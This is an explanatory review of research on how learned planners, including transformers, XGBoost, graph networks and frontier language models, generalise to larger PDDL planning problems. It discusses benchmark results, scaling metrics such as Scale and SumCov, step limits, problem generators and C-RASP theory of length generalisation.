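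In each round, a node's new colour combines its old colour with its neighbours' colours. After one round, A's colour stands for "a clear block on the table that belongs on top of another block", while C's stands for "a block on the table with something on it". After a second round, the colour of the fact on(B, C) also describes the situations of B and C. Gupta and colleagues stop after two rounds and count how often each colour has occurred. In Blocksworld, this gives a vector of 172 counts, however many blocks there are.

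Two rounds can describe a pair of touching blocks but not a whole tower, so if two towers look alike locally, the counts can't show which one contains a block that the goal requires.

The alternative encoding used fixed slots. With A, B and C numbered 1 to 3, the slots for the same state contain 0, 3 and 0, because A is on the table, B is on block 3 and C is on the table. In a problem with twelve blocks, a slot can contain 12, a number that never appeared in training. Systems with this encoding solved none of the larger instances in Blocksworld, Gripper or Logistics, and at most 16% in VisitAll. The rest of the setup was the same, so this is strong evidence that the encoding matters.

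### Results on the larger problems

Gupta and colleagues trained two kinds of model, an LSTM and XGBoost, to predict the next state's pattern counts. The LSTM is a neural network with a memory of earlier steps, while XGBoost combines many decision trees and has no memory. Each predicts either the new counts directly or how the counts will change.

The table gives coverage on the extrapolation sets described earlier, such as problems with 9 to 17 blocks after training on 4 to 7. In Gripper, a robot with two grippers carries balls from one room to another. The three plan-generation methods for the symmetry-aware transformer differ in how much they use the true action model.

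| System | Blocksworld | Gripper | VisitAll | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanGPT, best method | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Symmetry-aware transformer, unaided | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The same, inapplicable actions blocked | 13% | 15% | 15% | 0% |
| The same, also restarted from each new state | 0% | 79% | 64% | 0% |
| LSTM with pattern counts, better version | 15% | 42% | 72% | 0% |
| XGBoost with pattern counts, predicting changes | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

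The LSTM's result in Gripper is uncertain because Gupta and colleagues report it as 42% in two places and 25% in a third, but both figures are well below the transformer's 79%.

No system did well in every domain. XGBoost was best in Blocksworld and VisitAll but failed completely in Gripper. It failed there even on unseen problems within the training sizes, so extrapolation wasn't the cause. Gupta and colleagues take the failure as a sign that Gripper requires memory under their encoding. The domain itself doesn't require memory, since a simple rule based on the current state solves it optimally: fill both grippers in the first room, empty them in the second, and repeat. XGBoost had only four training problems from which to learn this rule.

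Predicting changes in the counts instead of the new counts raised XGBoost's coverage from 25% to 50% in Blocksworld and from 15% to 100% in VisitAll. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to actions changing only a small part of the state. Another likely reason is that decision trees are poor at predicting values outside their training range. A 121-cell grid can produce counts much larger than any in training, but a single move changes a few counts by small amounts on a grid of any size.

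XGBoost's true success rate on Blocksworld problems of this kind is very uncertain because it was tested on only 20. It solved 10 of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 73%. That is still clearly better than the transformer's 13%.

The systems also had different amounts of training data, although both groups started from the same nine Blocksworld training problems. For the symmetry-aware transformer, the researchers sampled from all the reachable states of each problem, and one seven-block problem has 65,990 of them. Gupta and colleagues used only the states along the plans. Their models had far less data but did better in two domains, which supports their view that the representation matters more than the size of the model or dataset.

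In Logistics, every learned system failed on the larger problems. The LSTM had solved 85% of unseen problems within the range of training sizes, so its success there didn't predict this failure. A program can quickly find a valid plan by delivering one package at a time, so the problems aren't inherently hard. Gupta and colleagues suggest that predicting one step at a time doesn't capture the coordination between trucks and aeroplanes. *Symmetry-Aware Transformer Training for Automated Planning* points out that graph networks also fail in this domain, because of limits on what they can express.

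### Help from the true action model

The results depend heavily on the program used with the network. When the symmetry-aware transformer generated plans without such a program, it solved 7% of the larger Blocksworld problems and none in the other domains. Its best results came when a program blocked every action that the true model ruled out. In the version that did better on Gripper and VisitAll, the program also computed the exact new state after each action and gave it to the network as a new problem, so the network never had to track the state for more than one action.

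The same aid hurt performance in Blocksworld, where restarting from each new state reduced coverage from 13% to zero. Restarting failed even with eight blocks, where the system solved every problem without it. One possible cause is that a network with no record of its earlier actions can undo its own work and repeat the same few moves indefinitely. Anyone who picks the best method for each domain after seeing the test results would overestimate how well the system does on a new domain.

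All of Gupta and colleagues' models get similar help, because their program picks the true successor closest to the network's prediction. A prediction can be quite wrong and still be closest to the right successor. The 50% and 100% in the table therefore measure a learned guide combined with a perfect action model. If the action model were also learned, its errors would add to the guide's.

This help makes the perfect score in VisitAll hard to interpret. The limit of ten steps per object allows 240 moves on a grid with 24 cells, and an agent making random valid moves would probably visit every cell in that time fairly often. It would succeed less often on the largest grids, but comparing the learned planners with such an agent would still be informative, and neither study does this. The slot-based models had the same decoder and step limit and solved at most 16%, so valid moves alone aren't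 enough, though a deterministic system can get stuck in a loop that a random walk would escape.

### Graph networks on hundreds of blocks

Graph networks are the most successful of the specially trained policies on very large problems. They keep a vector of numbers for each object and update these vectors by passing messages between objects that appear in the same fact. They apply the same learned function to every fact with the same predicate, so they can process any number of objects.

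Aichmüller, Ståhlberg and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies*, tested learned policies on the 2023 competition problems, including one with 488 blocks. They report that their policies outperform earlier learned policies and LAMA, which none of the competition's entrants beat overall.

Their policies run a short search from the current state to find states that sequences of actions can reach. The network then picks one of these states to jump to, instead of choosing a single action. The search keeps a state only if it contains a fact that the search hasn't encountered before, which limits the number of states to roughly the number of possible facts. In a delivery domain, for example, the agent can reach and pick up a package in one jump and deliver it in another. Delivering n packages therefore takes 2n jumps, however large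 the grid is, and the network doesn't have to plan long routes.

Even this search becomes slow with hundreds of blocks. Blocksworld with n blocks has (n + 1)² possible facts, or 239,121 for 488 blocks. Aichmüller and colleagues reduce the number by ignoring all but one object in each fact when they check whether it is new. The fact on(A, B) becomes "A is on some block" and "some block is on B". That leaves 5n + 1 = 2,441 facts to check, plus the facts in the goal, which they leave unchanged. This can discard states that the original search would have kept, so the search is no longer guaranteed to reach certain simple goals.

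A second change reduces the network's memory use by more than a factor of ten. Earlier versions encoded every reachable state separately, although most of the facts were the same. The new version encodes the current state once and adds only the facts that differ in each reachable state.

These policies also depend on the true action model, since the search uses it to generate states. Beating LAMA means less than it might seem to, because LAMA has to work in every domain and knows nothing specific about Blocksworld, while a policy trained on Blocksworld can specialise. The organisers' own Blocksworld strategy, which unstacks the misplaced blocks and then builds the goal towers, produced a valid plan for every instance in the competition, so a policy that had fully learned it would too.

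### Pretrained language models

Large language models receive a planning problem as text and write the whole plan, usually without being trained specifically for its domain. Early results were poor. In *PlanBench*, GPT-4 solved only 12 of 600 Blocksworld problems when random strings replaced the names of actions and predicates.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) reported very different results in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 competition, using the competition's size ranges. Their Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench. Each model received the domain and problem in PDDL, along with two worked examples from other domains, and had one attempt without tools. A plan counted only if it passed the validator VAL.

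The table compares two language models with Scorpion Maidu, a classical planner that won another track of the 2023 competition. The last column shows Gemini's results after the researchers replaced every name with a random string.

| Domain and largest size | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 477 blocks | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack, sandwiches for 284 children | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
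| Floortile, 899 tiles to paint | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic, a lift with 470 passengers | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers, 29 planetary rovers | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban, 78 boxes | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner, 474 spanners to collect | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport, 49 vehicles | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| Total of 360 | 234 | 205 | 245 | 231 |

Results improved quickly between model generations. GPT-3.5 solved no problems, and GPT-4.1 solved 20 with normal names and none with random names. GPT-5 solved 205 with normal names and 152 with random names, and one of its valid plans, for the lift domain, had 1,729 steps. By contrast, the specially trained transformers in the previous table mostly failed on problems with 17 blocks or fewer.

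The language models do best where a plan repeats the same pattern many times, as in Childsnack and Spanner. They still do much worse than the classical planners in Rovers and Sokoban. They also need far more computing resources. The classical planners ran on one CPU core with 8 GiB of memory for at most 30 minutes, while DeepSeek-R1, one of the language models, needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory. As with the graph networks, comparing the models with general-purpose planners is a less demanding test than comparing them with a short program written for each domain.

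### When the training data are unknown

In the earlier experiments, the researchers chose the training problems, so they knew exactly which test problems were larger. Developers of commercial language models don't publish their training data, which may include problems with 500 blocks, since the competition's problems and code are all available online. Corrêa and colleagues wrote new problems, so the models couldn't have copied memorised plans, but the models may still have been trained on problems of the same size. The results are good evidence that a model can solve problems of a given size, but they can't establish that it can solve larger problems than those it was trained on.

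Random names only partly solve this, because Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognised a disguised domain from its structure. It consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, and never the other four. With the new names, it solved seven fewer problems in the domains it recognised (a net figure that includes a gain of four in Transport) and seven fewer in those it didn't. If recognition were the main reason for its success, it should have lost more in the domains it didn't recognise. The comparison is rough, with only four domains per group, but it suggests that the model doesn't depend on recalling a domain.

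The models also don't need to discover a general procedure. In Blocksworld, Gemini often used the put-everything-on-the-table procedure, which papers have described for decades. In such cases, the test mainly measures whether the model can carry out a known procedure for hundreds of steps without an error. This ability is useful but quite different from inferring the procedure from a few small examples, as the specially trained systems must do.

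### Output limits that look like planning failures

Long plans can exceed the amount of text a language model can write. Gemini's reasoning on the problems with random names sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens (words or pieces of words). The longest Blocksworld plan that LAMA found for these problems has 1,194 actions, so the limit allows about 55 tokens of reasoning per action. That is too few to write out the positions of all 477 blocks after every move, so the model needs a more compact way to track them. It's impossible to tell from coverage alone whether a model chose a wrong action or ran out of tokens.

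In 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size, including Blocksworld and the Tower of Hanoi. Their paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*, reported that accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that models couldn't write out the longest solutions within their output limits. The Tower of Hanoi with n disks needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen. Lawsen also pointed out that the models were counted as failing some river-crossing puzzles that had no solution.

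The objection is right about the largest puzzles but doesn't explain all the failures. If a move takes ten tokens, a limit of 64,000 tokens has room for 6,400 moves, which is enough for twelve disks (4,095 moves) but not for thirteen (8,191). Models had already failed at around ten disks, where the solution would have fitted. The Apple researchers also observed that the models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles neared the size at which accuracy collapsed, although they had tokens left. Some models may have stopped early because the full list of moves would be long, which doesn't necessarily mean they failed to understand the task.

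Smaller systems have such limits too. Plansformer was trained with a limit of 150 output tokens. An action such as "unstack b4 b2" probably takes six or seven tokens, so about 20 to 25 actions would fit. Building one tower from 17 blocks that all start on the table takes 32 actions. If the later test kept this limit, some of Plansformer's scores of zero were unavoidable, whatever it had learned about Blocksworld.

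The symmetry-aware transformer could output at most 500 tokens per plan. In Gripper, picking up or dropping a ball takes four tokens and moving takes three. An optimal plan for 42 balls has 125 actions and 459 tokens, which fits within the limit. A plan that carries one ball at a time is also valid, but at 167 actions and 585 tokens it would count as a failure. In VisitAll, 500 tokens are enough for 166 moves on a grid of 121 cells, while Gupta and colleagues allowed 1,210. XGBoost's higher limit may therefore explain some of the gap between its 100% and the transformer's 64%.

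## Measuring how the success rate changes with problem size

The Blocksworld test set of the 2023 competition ranges from 5 to 500 blocks but has only 90 problems. The 30 hard problems can include at most 30 of the 341 sizes from 160 to 500. Most sizes that occur have only one or two problems, so a policy's coverage at any size is nearly always 0% or 100%. If a policy's true success rate falls gradually from 90% at 20 blocks to 40% at 50, the results will look like a random mix of successes and failures.

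*Per-Domain Generalizing Policies* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) measures how a graph network's coverage, the share of problems it solves, changes with the number of blocks in Blocksworld. On the planning competition's problems, coverage mostly jumped between 0% and 100%. When the researchers generated many new problems of every size, coverage clearly declined as the number of blocks rose.

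### Generating problems of a given size

Gros and colleagues define the size of a problem as its number of objects. This is easy to control in Blocksworld, but many problem generators don't accept a number of objects as input. The generator for Childsnack, where the task is to make sandwiches and serve them to children, asks for the numbers of children (c), trays (t) and sandwiches (s). It adds bread and a filling for each child, plus three tables, and it requires at least as many sandwiches as children. The number of objects is therefore

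n = 3c + t + s + 3, with c ≤ s.

A constraint solver lists every combination of c, t and s that gives the desired size n. The researchers pick one at random, with equal probability, and run the generator with it. They also randomise settings that don't affect the size, such as the share of children with allergies.

Giving every combination the same probability has the side effect that the amount of work grows much more slowly than the number of objects. Assuming at least one child and one tray, six combinations give 12 objects, and five of them have a single child. With 95 objects, a problem has 8 children on average and never more than 22. Most of the other objects are spare trays and sandwiches. In Blocksworld, every new object is a block that may have to move, so a size of 95 isn't comparable between the two domains.

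The test starts with the smallest possible problems. At each size, the policy attempts newly generated problems until the estimate of its coverage is precise enough, and then the test moves to the next size. The test stops when coverage is below 30% at two consecutive sizes.

### How many runs each size needs

Each run either succeeds or fails, so the usual approximation for the number of runs is

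k = z² · p(1 − p) / h²,

where p is the coverage, h is the half-width of the confidence interval, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Near 50% coverage, a half-width of 10 percentage points takes 1.96² · 0.25 / 0.1², or about 96 runs. At 90% coverage, 35 runs are enough. Gros and colleagues chose a half-width of 5 points at 90% confidence (z = 1.645), which takes about 271 runs near 50% coverage. A curve over 60 sizes could therefore need up to 16,000 runs.

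Their program recomputes the interval after every run and stops once the interval is narrow enough, rather than fixing the number of runs in advance. This saves many runs when coverage is close to 0% or 100%. However, the rule doesn't guarantee the stated confidence. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, explain that it reaches that confidence only as the required width approaches zero. For example, a policy with 80% coverage has a 33% chance of solving its first five problems. If it does, the results don't vary, so the computed interval has zero width, and a program without a minimum number of runs would stop and report 100% coverage.

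A bound proved by Okamoto in 1959 gives a real guarantee, whatever the true coverage is:

k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2h²),

where δ is the accepted probability of error. This requires 185 runs for 10 points at 95% confidence and 600 for 5 points at 90%. Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval, which gives the same guarantee with fewer runs. The weakness of the stopping rule probably has little effect on the overall shape of a curve, because an isolated error would stand out from the neighbouring sizes. It is a bigger problem for anyone who quotes the coverage at one particular size.

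### Scale and SumCov

Gros and colleagues summarise each curve with two scores. Scale is the largest size a policy reaches before its coverage falls below 30% twice in a row. SumCov adds the coverages at all sizes up to that point, counting 100% as 1, so it measures the area under the curve.

The two scores can rank policies differently. *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies for Classical Planning* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, compares two Blocksworld policies. The first has a Scale of 33 and a SumCov of 15.4, and the second has a Scale of 19 and a SumCov of 16.1. The second solved about 85% of the problems within its range, while the first solved about 47% within its own. The second policy would be the better choice for anyone who only needs to solve problems with up to 19 blocks.

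SumCov isn't comparable between domains, because some domains have no problems of certain sizes. VisitAll grids are square, so only 21 sizes exist from 4 to 484 cells, and a perfect policy would have a SumCov of 21 over that range.

### Selecting a policy on larger problems

The researchers also used growing problems to choose which version of a network to keep. They trained graph networks to imitate a planner that finds optimal plans. The networks estimate how many steps remain from each state, and the policy moves to the successor with the lowest estimate, without ever returning to an earlier state. Each training run makes 100 passes over the data, and each pass produces a slightly different network. The researchers compared three ways of choosing among these networks:

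- **Fixed set, loss:** choose the network whose estimates are closest to the planner's on 12 problems slightly larger than those in training.
- **Fixed set, coverage:** choose the network that solves the most of those 12 problems.
- **Dynamic validation:** generate 10 problems at each size, starting just above the training sizes, and continue until coverage drops below 30%. Choose the network with the highest sum of coverages.

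The table gives Scale and then SumCov for the selected policies. In Satellite, spacecraft photograph targets, and in Rovers, vehicles collect samples and take images.

| Domain | Training sizes | Fixed set, loss | Fixed set, coverage | Dynamic validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 7–14 | 56 / 45.4 | 24 / 18.0 | 59 / 52.3 |
| Ferry | 8–15 | 107 / 72.2 | 57 / 37.7 | 148 / 99.3 |
| Satellite | 8–15 | 25 / 15.0 | 27 / 17.0 | 32 / 19.3 |
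| Transport | 8–15 | 23 / 11.5 | 37 / 24.0 | 67 / 41.3 |
| Childsnack | 8–15 | 67 / 37.1 | 54 / 26.5 | 95 / 51.6 |
| Rovers | 10–17 | 15 / 3.4 | 27 / 12.6 | 32 / 16.3 |
| Gripper | 8–15 | 40 / 29.8 | 27 / 24.4 | 74 / 54.0 |
| VisitAll | 4–49 | 64 / 4.8 | 196 / 9.9 | 484 / 17.1 |
| Logistics | 8–15 | 13 / 6.1 | 15 / 7.4 | 29 / 15.3 |

All three methods chose from the same training runs, so the differences come entirely from the selection. In Ferry, two of the methods reached a Scale of 57 and 107, and the third reached 148. The researchers ended that test at 150 objects, while coverage was still above the threshold. In Logistics, the same two methods reached 13 and 15, and the third reached 29. The policy selected by loss had the Scale of 13, which is below the largest training size, so it was already failing on problems no larger than those it had trained on.

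Neither fixed-set method was consistently better. Coverage on 12 problems can take only 13 values, so many versions probably tied. The selection program replaces its current choice only when a later version scores higher, so once a version solves all 12 problems, no later version can replace it, even one that would do much better on larger problems. This may be why selection by coverage did so poorly in Blocksworld.

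Dynamic validation took about eight times as long as measuring coverage on the fixed set, but the extra time is needed only during training. It affects results enough to distort comparisons between network designs. If one research group selects its policies on larger problems than another group does, the first group's design may look twice as good for that reason alone.

A less obvious drawback of the improvement is that the largest problems in dynamic validation were often close in size to the largest in the final test, as Gros and colleagues observed. The final problems are newly generated, so the coverage estimates are still fair for problems from that generator. But the researchers kept the Blocksworld policy because it did well at many of the sizes between 15 and 59 blocks, so those sizes no longer count as untested. They could instead stop validation at 30 blocks, for example, and report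 the results above 30 separately.

The set of nine domains excludes Spanner and Miconic because every policy solved every problem, and Floortile because no policy solved any. It also excludes Sokoban, whose generator produced too many unsolvable problems.

### Policies that score actions

A policy that estimates the remaining steps from each successor state has to run its network on all of them before choosing an action. Larger problems usually have more applicable actions, so each decision becomes slower. In *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies*, a follow-up by much of the same team, Müller, Oster and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict Q-values instead. An action's Q-value is the cost of the best plan that starts with it. The network computes the Q-values of all applicable actions in one pass over the current state. Averaged over ten domains, this method was 4 to 18 times faster,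 depending on the network design.

At first, these policies generalised very poorly. The training data contain only the planner's actions, so they don't show that other actions are worse. In the best of the three designs, the predicted values of the planner's actions were off by only 0.54 steps on average, but the predicted values of the alternatives differed from these by only 0.71. Because the differences were so small, the policy often chose almost at random.

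Müller and colleagues fixed this by adding a penalty during training. If the optimal plan has six steps left, the network is penalized for predicting a value below seven for any alternative action. The average difference rose to 4.69, with almost no loss of accuracy. Any alternatives that are as good as the planner's choice get values that are too high, but this is harmless as long as the planner's choice keeps the lowest value. A second version raises this minimum further when a heuristic proves that an alternative is worse.

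The next table gives the results for the best network design with this second penalty. The Scale columns come from tests that ended at 100 objects, so a score of 100 means the policy never reached its limit. The last two columns give coverage on the 2023 competition's problems, where the policy and LAMA each had one minute and 8 GB of memory per problem. LAMA stopped at the first plan it found.

| Domain | Training sizes | Scale, state values | Scale, plain Q-values | Scale, Q-values with penalty | Competition, Q-values with penalty | Competition, LAMA |
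|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 2–16 | 52 | 5 | 55 | 78.9% | 56.7% |
| Childsnack | 8–38 | 71 | 16 | 100 | 54.4% | 35.2% |
| Ferry | 3–25 | 100 | 30 | 100 | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Floortile | 7–18 | 8 | 8 | 62 | 37.8% | 16.9% |
| Rovers | 10–26 | 53 | 36 | 100 | 37.8% | 57.8% |
| Satellite | 5–31 | 50 | 37 | 100 | 66.7% | 85.6% |
| Transport | 6–38 | 72 | 46 | 100 | 74.4% | 64.4% |

The average coverage on the competition's problems was 59.7% for these policies, 57.9% with the simpler penalty and 54.9% for LAMA. The overall lead was small, and LAMA was clearly better in Rovers and Satellite. LAMA had 30 minutes per problem in the competition itself, so the comparison favours systems that find a plan quickly.

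In Logistics, the Scale score rose from 47 with state values to 100 with the penalty. These scores can't be compared with the 29 from 2025, because the new training problems had up to 40 objects instead of 15 and the step limits were different.

The Rovers result shows that a curve up to 100 objects is a poor guide to performance on much larger problems. The policy never reached its limit in the scaling test, but it solved only 34 of the 90 competition problems. *Generating Instance Generators in PDDL Planning* (Müller, Rudolph and colleagues, 2026) reports that the competition's easy, medium and hard problems average 33, 236 and 1,125 objects across nine domains. Some failures may also be timeouts, since the policy had only a minute.

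### Step limits

The scaling tests limit the number of steps a policy can take. In 2025, the limit was three times the average length of the planner's plans on the largest training problems, plus one step per object. In Blocksworld, this was 120 + n steps for n blocks. In 2026, the limit was 100 steps plus one per object in every domain.

These limits are too strict for some correct policies. For example, putting every block on the table before building the goal towers takes 4(n − 3) actions when the start and goal each have three towers. This exceeds the 2025 limit at 45 or more blocks and the 2026 limit at 38 or more. A policy that had learned this procedure perfectly could therefore have a lower Scale than the graph networks, even though it would solve problems of any size given enough steps.

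The limit on plan length, rather than a failure to generalise, probably also determines where the graph networks' Blocksworld curves end. The 2026 policy has a Scale of 55, but it solved 71 of the 90 competition problems, for which Müller and colleagues report only time and memory limits. At least 11 of those 71 problems had 160 blocks or more, so the policy can solve problems with far more than 55 blocks. If its plans take about three actions per block, they exceed the limit of 100 + n steps from 51 blocks onwards. The same calculation for the 2025 study's limit gives 61 blocks, close to that study's Scale of 59.

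A fixed limit is even more restrictive. Müller, Rudolph and colleagues, in *Toward a General Framework for Evaluating Per-Domain Generalization*, tested a graph network, the LAMA planner and a Python program written by a language model with at most 120 steps per problem. In one of their Blocksworld tests, all the blocks start on the table and the goal is a single tower. The shortest plan has 2(n − 1) actions, so no system can succeed with 62 or more blocks. Below that size, the graph network and the program found optimal plans, while LAMA's success rate fell because its plans soon exceeded the limit. This drop is not evidence that LAMA had trouble finding plans.

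A strict step limit makes sense if long plans are useless in practice, but the score then measures plan quality as well as the ability to reach the goal. For Blocksworld, a limit of 4(n − 1) steps would not penalise the simple procedure.

### The choice of problem generator

Each point on a scaling curve is an average over problems from a particular generator. The competition's Blocksworld generator tends to produce only a few towers, for example, so problems with many short towers have little influence on the results. A generator can also produce large but trivial problems, such as the Transport problem with 500 trucks and a single package that Gros and colleagues mention.

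*Generating Instance Generators in PDDL Planning* describes a method in which a user specifies conditions in formal logic and a language model writes a program to generate problems that meet them. Other programs check that each problem is legal and meets the conditions. The researchers asked two small language models, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini, to write plans for Transport problems. On ordinary problems, both models' coverage quickly fell to nearly zero as size increased. The researchers then generated problems in which a single package had to travel one or two roads and a vehicle was already beside it. These problems take only three or four actions, however many other objects there are. GPT-5.4 mini's coverage stayed above 75% at all sizes, while GPT-5.4 nano's stayed below 50%. The number of objects alone therefore doesn't explain the decline on ordinary problems, and testing only on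 those problems would have missed a large difference between the models.

An average success rate can also hide failures on a specific kind of problem. In the Satellite domain, a planning program written by a language model solved 80% to 100% of ordinary problems. Its success rate dropped sharply when every satellite started with an instrument switched on, a situation missing from its training problems. A graph network's success rate stayed at nearly 100%.

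Restricting the problems can accidentally make them easier. For *Toward a General Framework for Evaluating Per-Domain Generalization*, a language model modified the Satellite generator so that at least one satellite started with an instrument switched on. Without being asked, it also made the generator add a suitable satellite for every requested photograph. The graph network and LAMA then solved nearly all the problems, but the Python program, which had the same fault, solved only 40% to 80%.

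## Theory of when transformers and graph networks generalise to larger problems

A test only includes problems up to some size, so its results can't show directly what happens on larger ones. For some combinations of network and domain, mathematical results give reason to expect success or failure on those larger problems. Sarrof and colleagues proved such results for transformers that verify plans. Other work describes states that graph networks can't distinguish, however much they are trained.

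### Four classes of domain

The difficulty of verifying a plan depends on how actions can change the facts. Sarrof and colleagues distinguish four classes of domain. In a delete-free domain, actions only add facts. In a well-formed domain, they can also delete facts, but every effect of an applicable action must change the state. General STRIPS has no such restriction, so an action can add a fact that is already true. The least restricted class also allows conditional effects, which depend on the current state.

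The Colors domain described earlier has a well-formed version, which forbids redundant additions and removals, and a general STRIPS version, which permits them. The table follows the colour red through a short plan in each version, starting with an empty bag.

| Step | Well-formed plan | Additions minus removals | Red in bag? | General STRIPS plan | Additions minus removals | Red in bag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
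| 1 | add red | 1 | yes | add red | 1 | yes |
| 2 | remove red | 0 | no | add red | 2 | yes |
| 3 | add red | 1 | yes | remove red | 1 | no |

Both plans contain two additions and one removal, but red ends up in the bag only in the well-formed plan. Additions and removals have to alternate in a well-formed plan, so the number of additions minus the number of removals is always 1 when red is in the bag and 0 when it isn't. In the general version, counts aren't enough, and a verifier has to find the last action that affected the fact, which stick-breaking attention does by design.

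Blocksworld is well-formed as long as the initial state is legal. If clear(B) is true at the start, stack(A, B) deletes it and unstack(A, B) adds it back. The count is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, so B is clear again.

### Programs that count

C-RASP is a small programming language that researchers use to predict which tasks transformers can learn and generalise to longer inputs. A program can read the symbol at a position, count the earlier positions that satisfy a condition, add, subtract and compare counts, and combine true-or-false results with "and", "or" and "not". Transformers can easily implement these operations. For example, an attention head that spreads its weight evenly over all earlier positions computes the share of them that have some property. The theorems use an extended version of the language that can also look back a fixed number of positions, so it can read an action's name together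 with its arguments.

Huang and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under an idealised model of training, transformers generalise to longer inputs on any task that has such a program. In experiments, transformers have tended to fail on longer inputs when a task provably has no such program.

For a well-formed domain with a fixed set of objects, Sarrof and colleagues wrote a program that verifies plans. For each fact p, it computes

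value(p) = initial(p) + additions(p) − deletions(p),

where initial(p) is 1 if p is true at the start and 0 otherwise. At each action, the program checks that the preconditions had the right values just before. It accepts the plan if it has counted no failed checks by the end and every goal fact has the value 1. Delete-free domains are simpler still, because a fact is true if it was true initially or if at least one action has added it.

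Two formal languages, or sets of strings, mark the limits of this approach. FlipFlop contains the strings of a, b and e in which the last symbol other than e is b. It includes abee but not bae. Sarrof and colleagues turn it into a planning problem with a single fact, which action a makes false, action b makes true and action e leaves unchanged. The fact starts false and the goal is for it to be true at the end, so the valid plans are exactly the FlipFlop strings.

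PARITY is the set of strings of a's and b's with an even number of a's. The corresponding planning problem is Lights Out, a game in which pressing a light toggles it and its neighbours, and the goal is to turn every light off. A light that is off at the start will be off at the end only if the plan toggles it an even number of times. A C-RASP program can count the presses, but it has no operation that tests whether a count is even. Huang and colleagues proved that neither FlipFlop nor PARITY has a C-RASP program.

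With a fixed set of objects, plan verification therefore has a program for every delete-free domain and every well-formed domain. Some general STRIPS domains and some domains with conditional effects have no program, but other domains of these kinds may have one.

### New object names

A C-RASP program refers to each symbol by name, so it can't mention an object that appears only in larger problems. Sarrof and colleagues introduced C\*-RASP to deal with this. It divides the symbols into a fixed set, which contains the names of actions and predicates, and a growing set of object names. Programs can check whether the object names at two places in the input match, but they can't refer to any particular object.

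In Blocksworld, for example, a program can check whether the initial state allows pick-up(x) by counting the places where "clear" is followed by the same name that follows "pick-up". The same comparison finds earlier actions that changed whether that block is clear. For stack(x, y), the program compares the second argument, because y stops being clear. The rule is the same for every block, whatever its number.

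Plan verification has a C\*-RASP program for every delete-free and every well-formed domain, even as the number of objects grows. The theory therefore predicts that transformers can learn to verify plans that are both longer and involve more objects than those in training. FlipFlop and PARITY still have no C\*-RASP program, because comparing object names doesn't help with either.

### What the guarantee assumes

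The theorem describes an idealised learner that differs a lot from ordinary training. To handle inputs up to length n, this learner considers only networks that are correct on every input up to length n/2, with at most n/2 different object names. It picks the simplest of these, as measured by a penalty on depth, large parameters and interactions between distant positions. If the task has a C\*-RASP program, then beyond some threshold length, which the theorem doesn't specify, every network chosen this way works at twice its training length.

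No real training set could meet the requirement to include every short input. In the well-formed version of Colors, a problem with 25 combinations of colour and bag has 25 applicable actions in every state. It therefore has 25¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁰, executable plans of 100 actions, while the researchers trained on 1.72 million examples.

The theory also assumes that a network responds only to relative distances between positions and between the numbers that identify objects. Developers can encourage this by shifting the positions in each training example by a random offset, so that a 100-symbol input might occupy positions 1 to 100 one time and 58 to 157 another. The offsets also train the network's vectors for positions that short inputs would otherwise never reach. The proofs use some activation functions that real networks only approximate, and they cover learned absolute positional encodings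 or no positional encodings, but not rotary encodings.

The theorem doesn't apply to the standard transformers in the earlier experiments of Núñez-Molina and colleagues, because those networks used sinusoidal or rotary encodings and ordinary training. They failed on Blocksworld sequences longer than those in training, even with the same eight blocks. This is consistent with the theorem, although Blocksworld is well-formed and so permits generalisation.

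The results are also about checking plans, and it isn't clear how they carry over to generating them. The impossibility proofs use valid plans that contain loops, which a good planner would avoid.

### Matched experiments

Sarrof and colleagues tested these predictions on pairs of domains that describe the same activity but belong to different classes. They trained eight-layer transformers on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested them on plans of 101 to 200. In Heavy Grippers, a robot moves balls between rooms and has to recharge its battery by driving around before it can pick up a heavy ball.

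| Domain | Version | Predicted to generalise? | Result on 101–200 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colors | Well-formed | Yes | High accuracy |
| Colors | General STRIPS | No | Accuracy falls as plans get longer |
| Heavy Grippers | Well-formed | Yes | High accuracy |
| Heavy Grippers | Delete-free | Yes | High accuracy |
| Lights Out | Well-formed | Yes | Perfect accuracy |
| Lights Out | Conditional effects | No | Chance level |

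The Colors pair is the best evidence for the theory. Both networks were nearly perfect within the training lengths, but only the one for the general version got much worse at longer lengths. The tests described earlier, which varied plan length and the number of objects separately, showed the same pattern.

The separate tests in Heavy Grippers were less demanding. With plans of 100 actions, the verifier for the well-formed version scored 100% with up to 140 objects, and the one for the delete-free version scored 96% with 121 to 140. Under the recipe for the training data, plans of that length could include up to about 129 objects, so most of this test was within the training range. With 140 objects and 180 to 199 actions, both beyond the training range, accuracy was 98% for the well-formed version and 90% for the delete-free one. Accuracy can therefore decline noticeably even where the theory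 predicts success.

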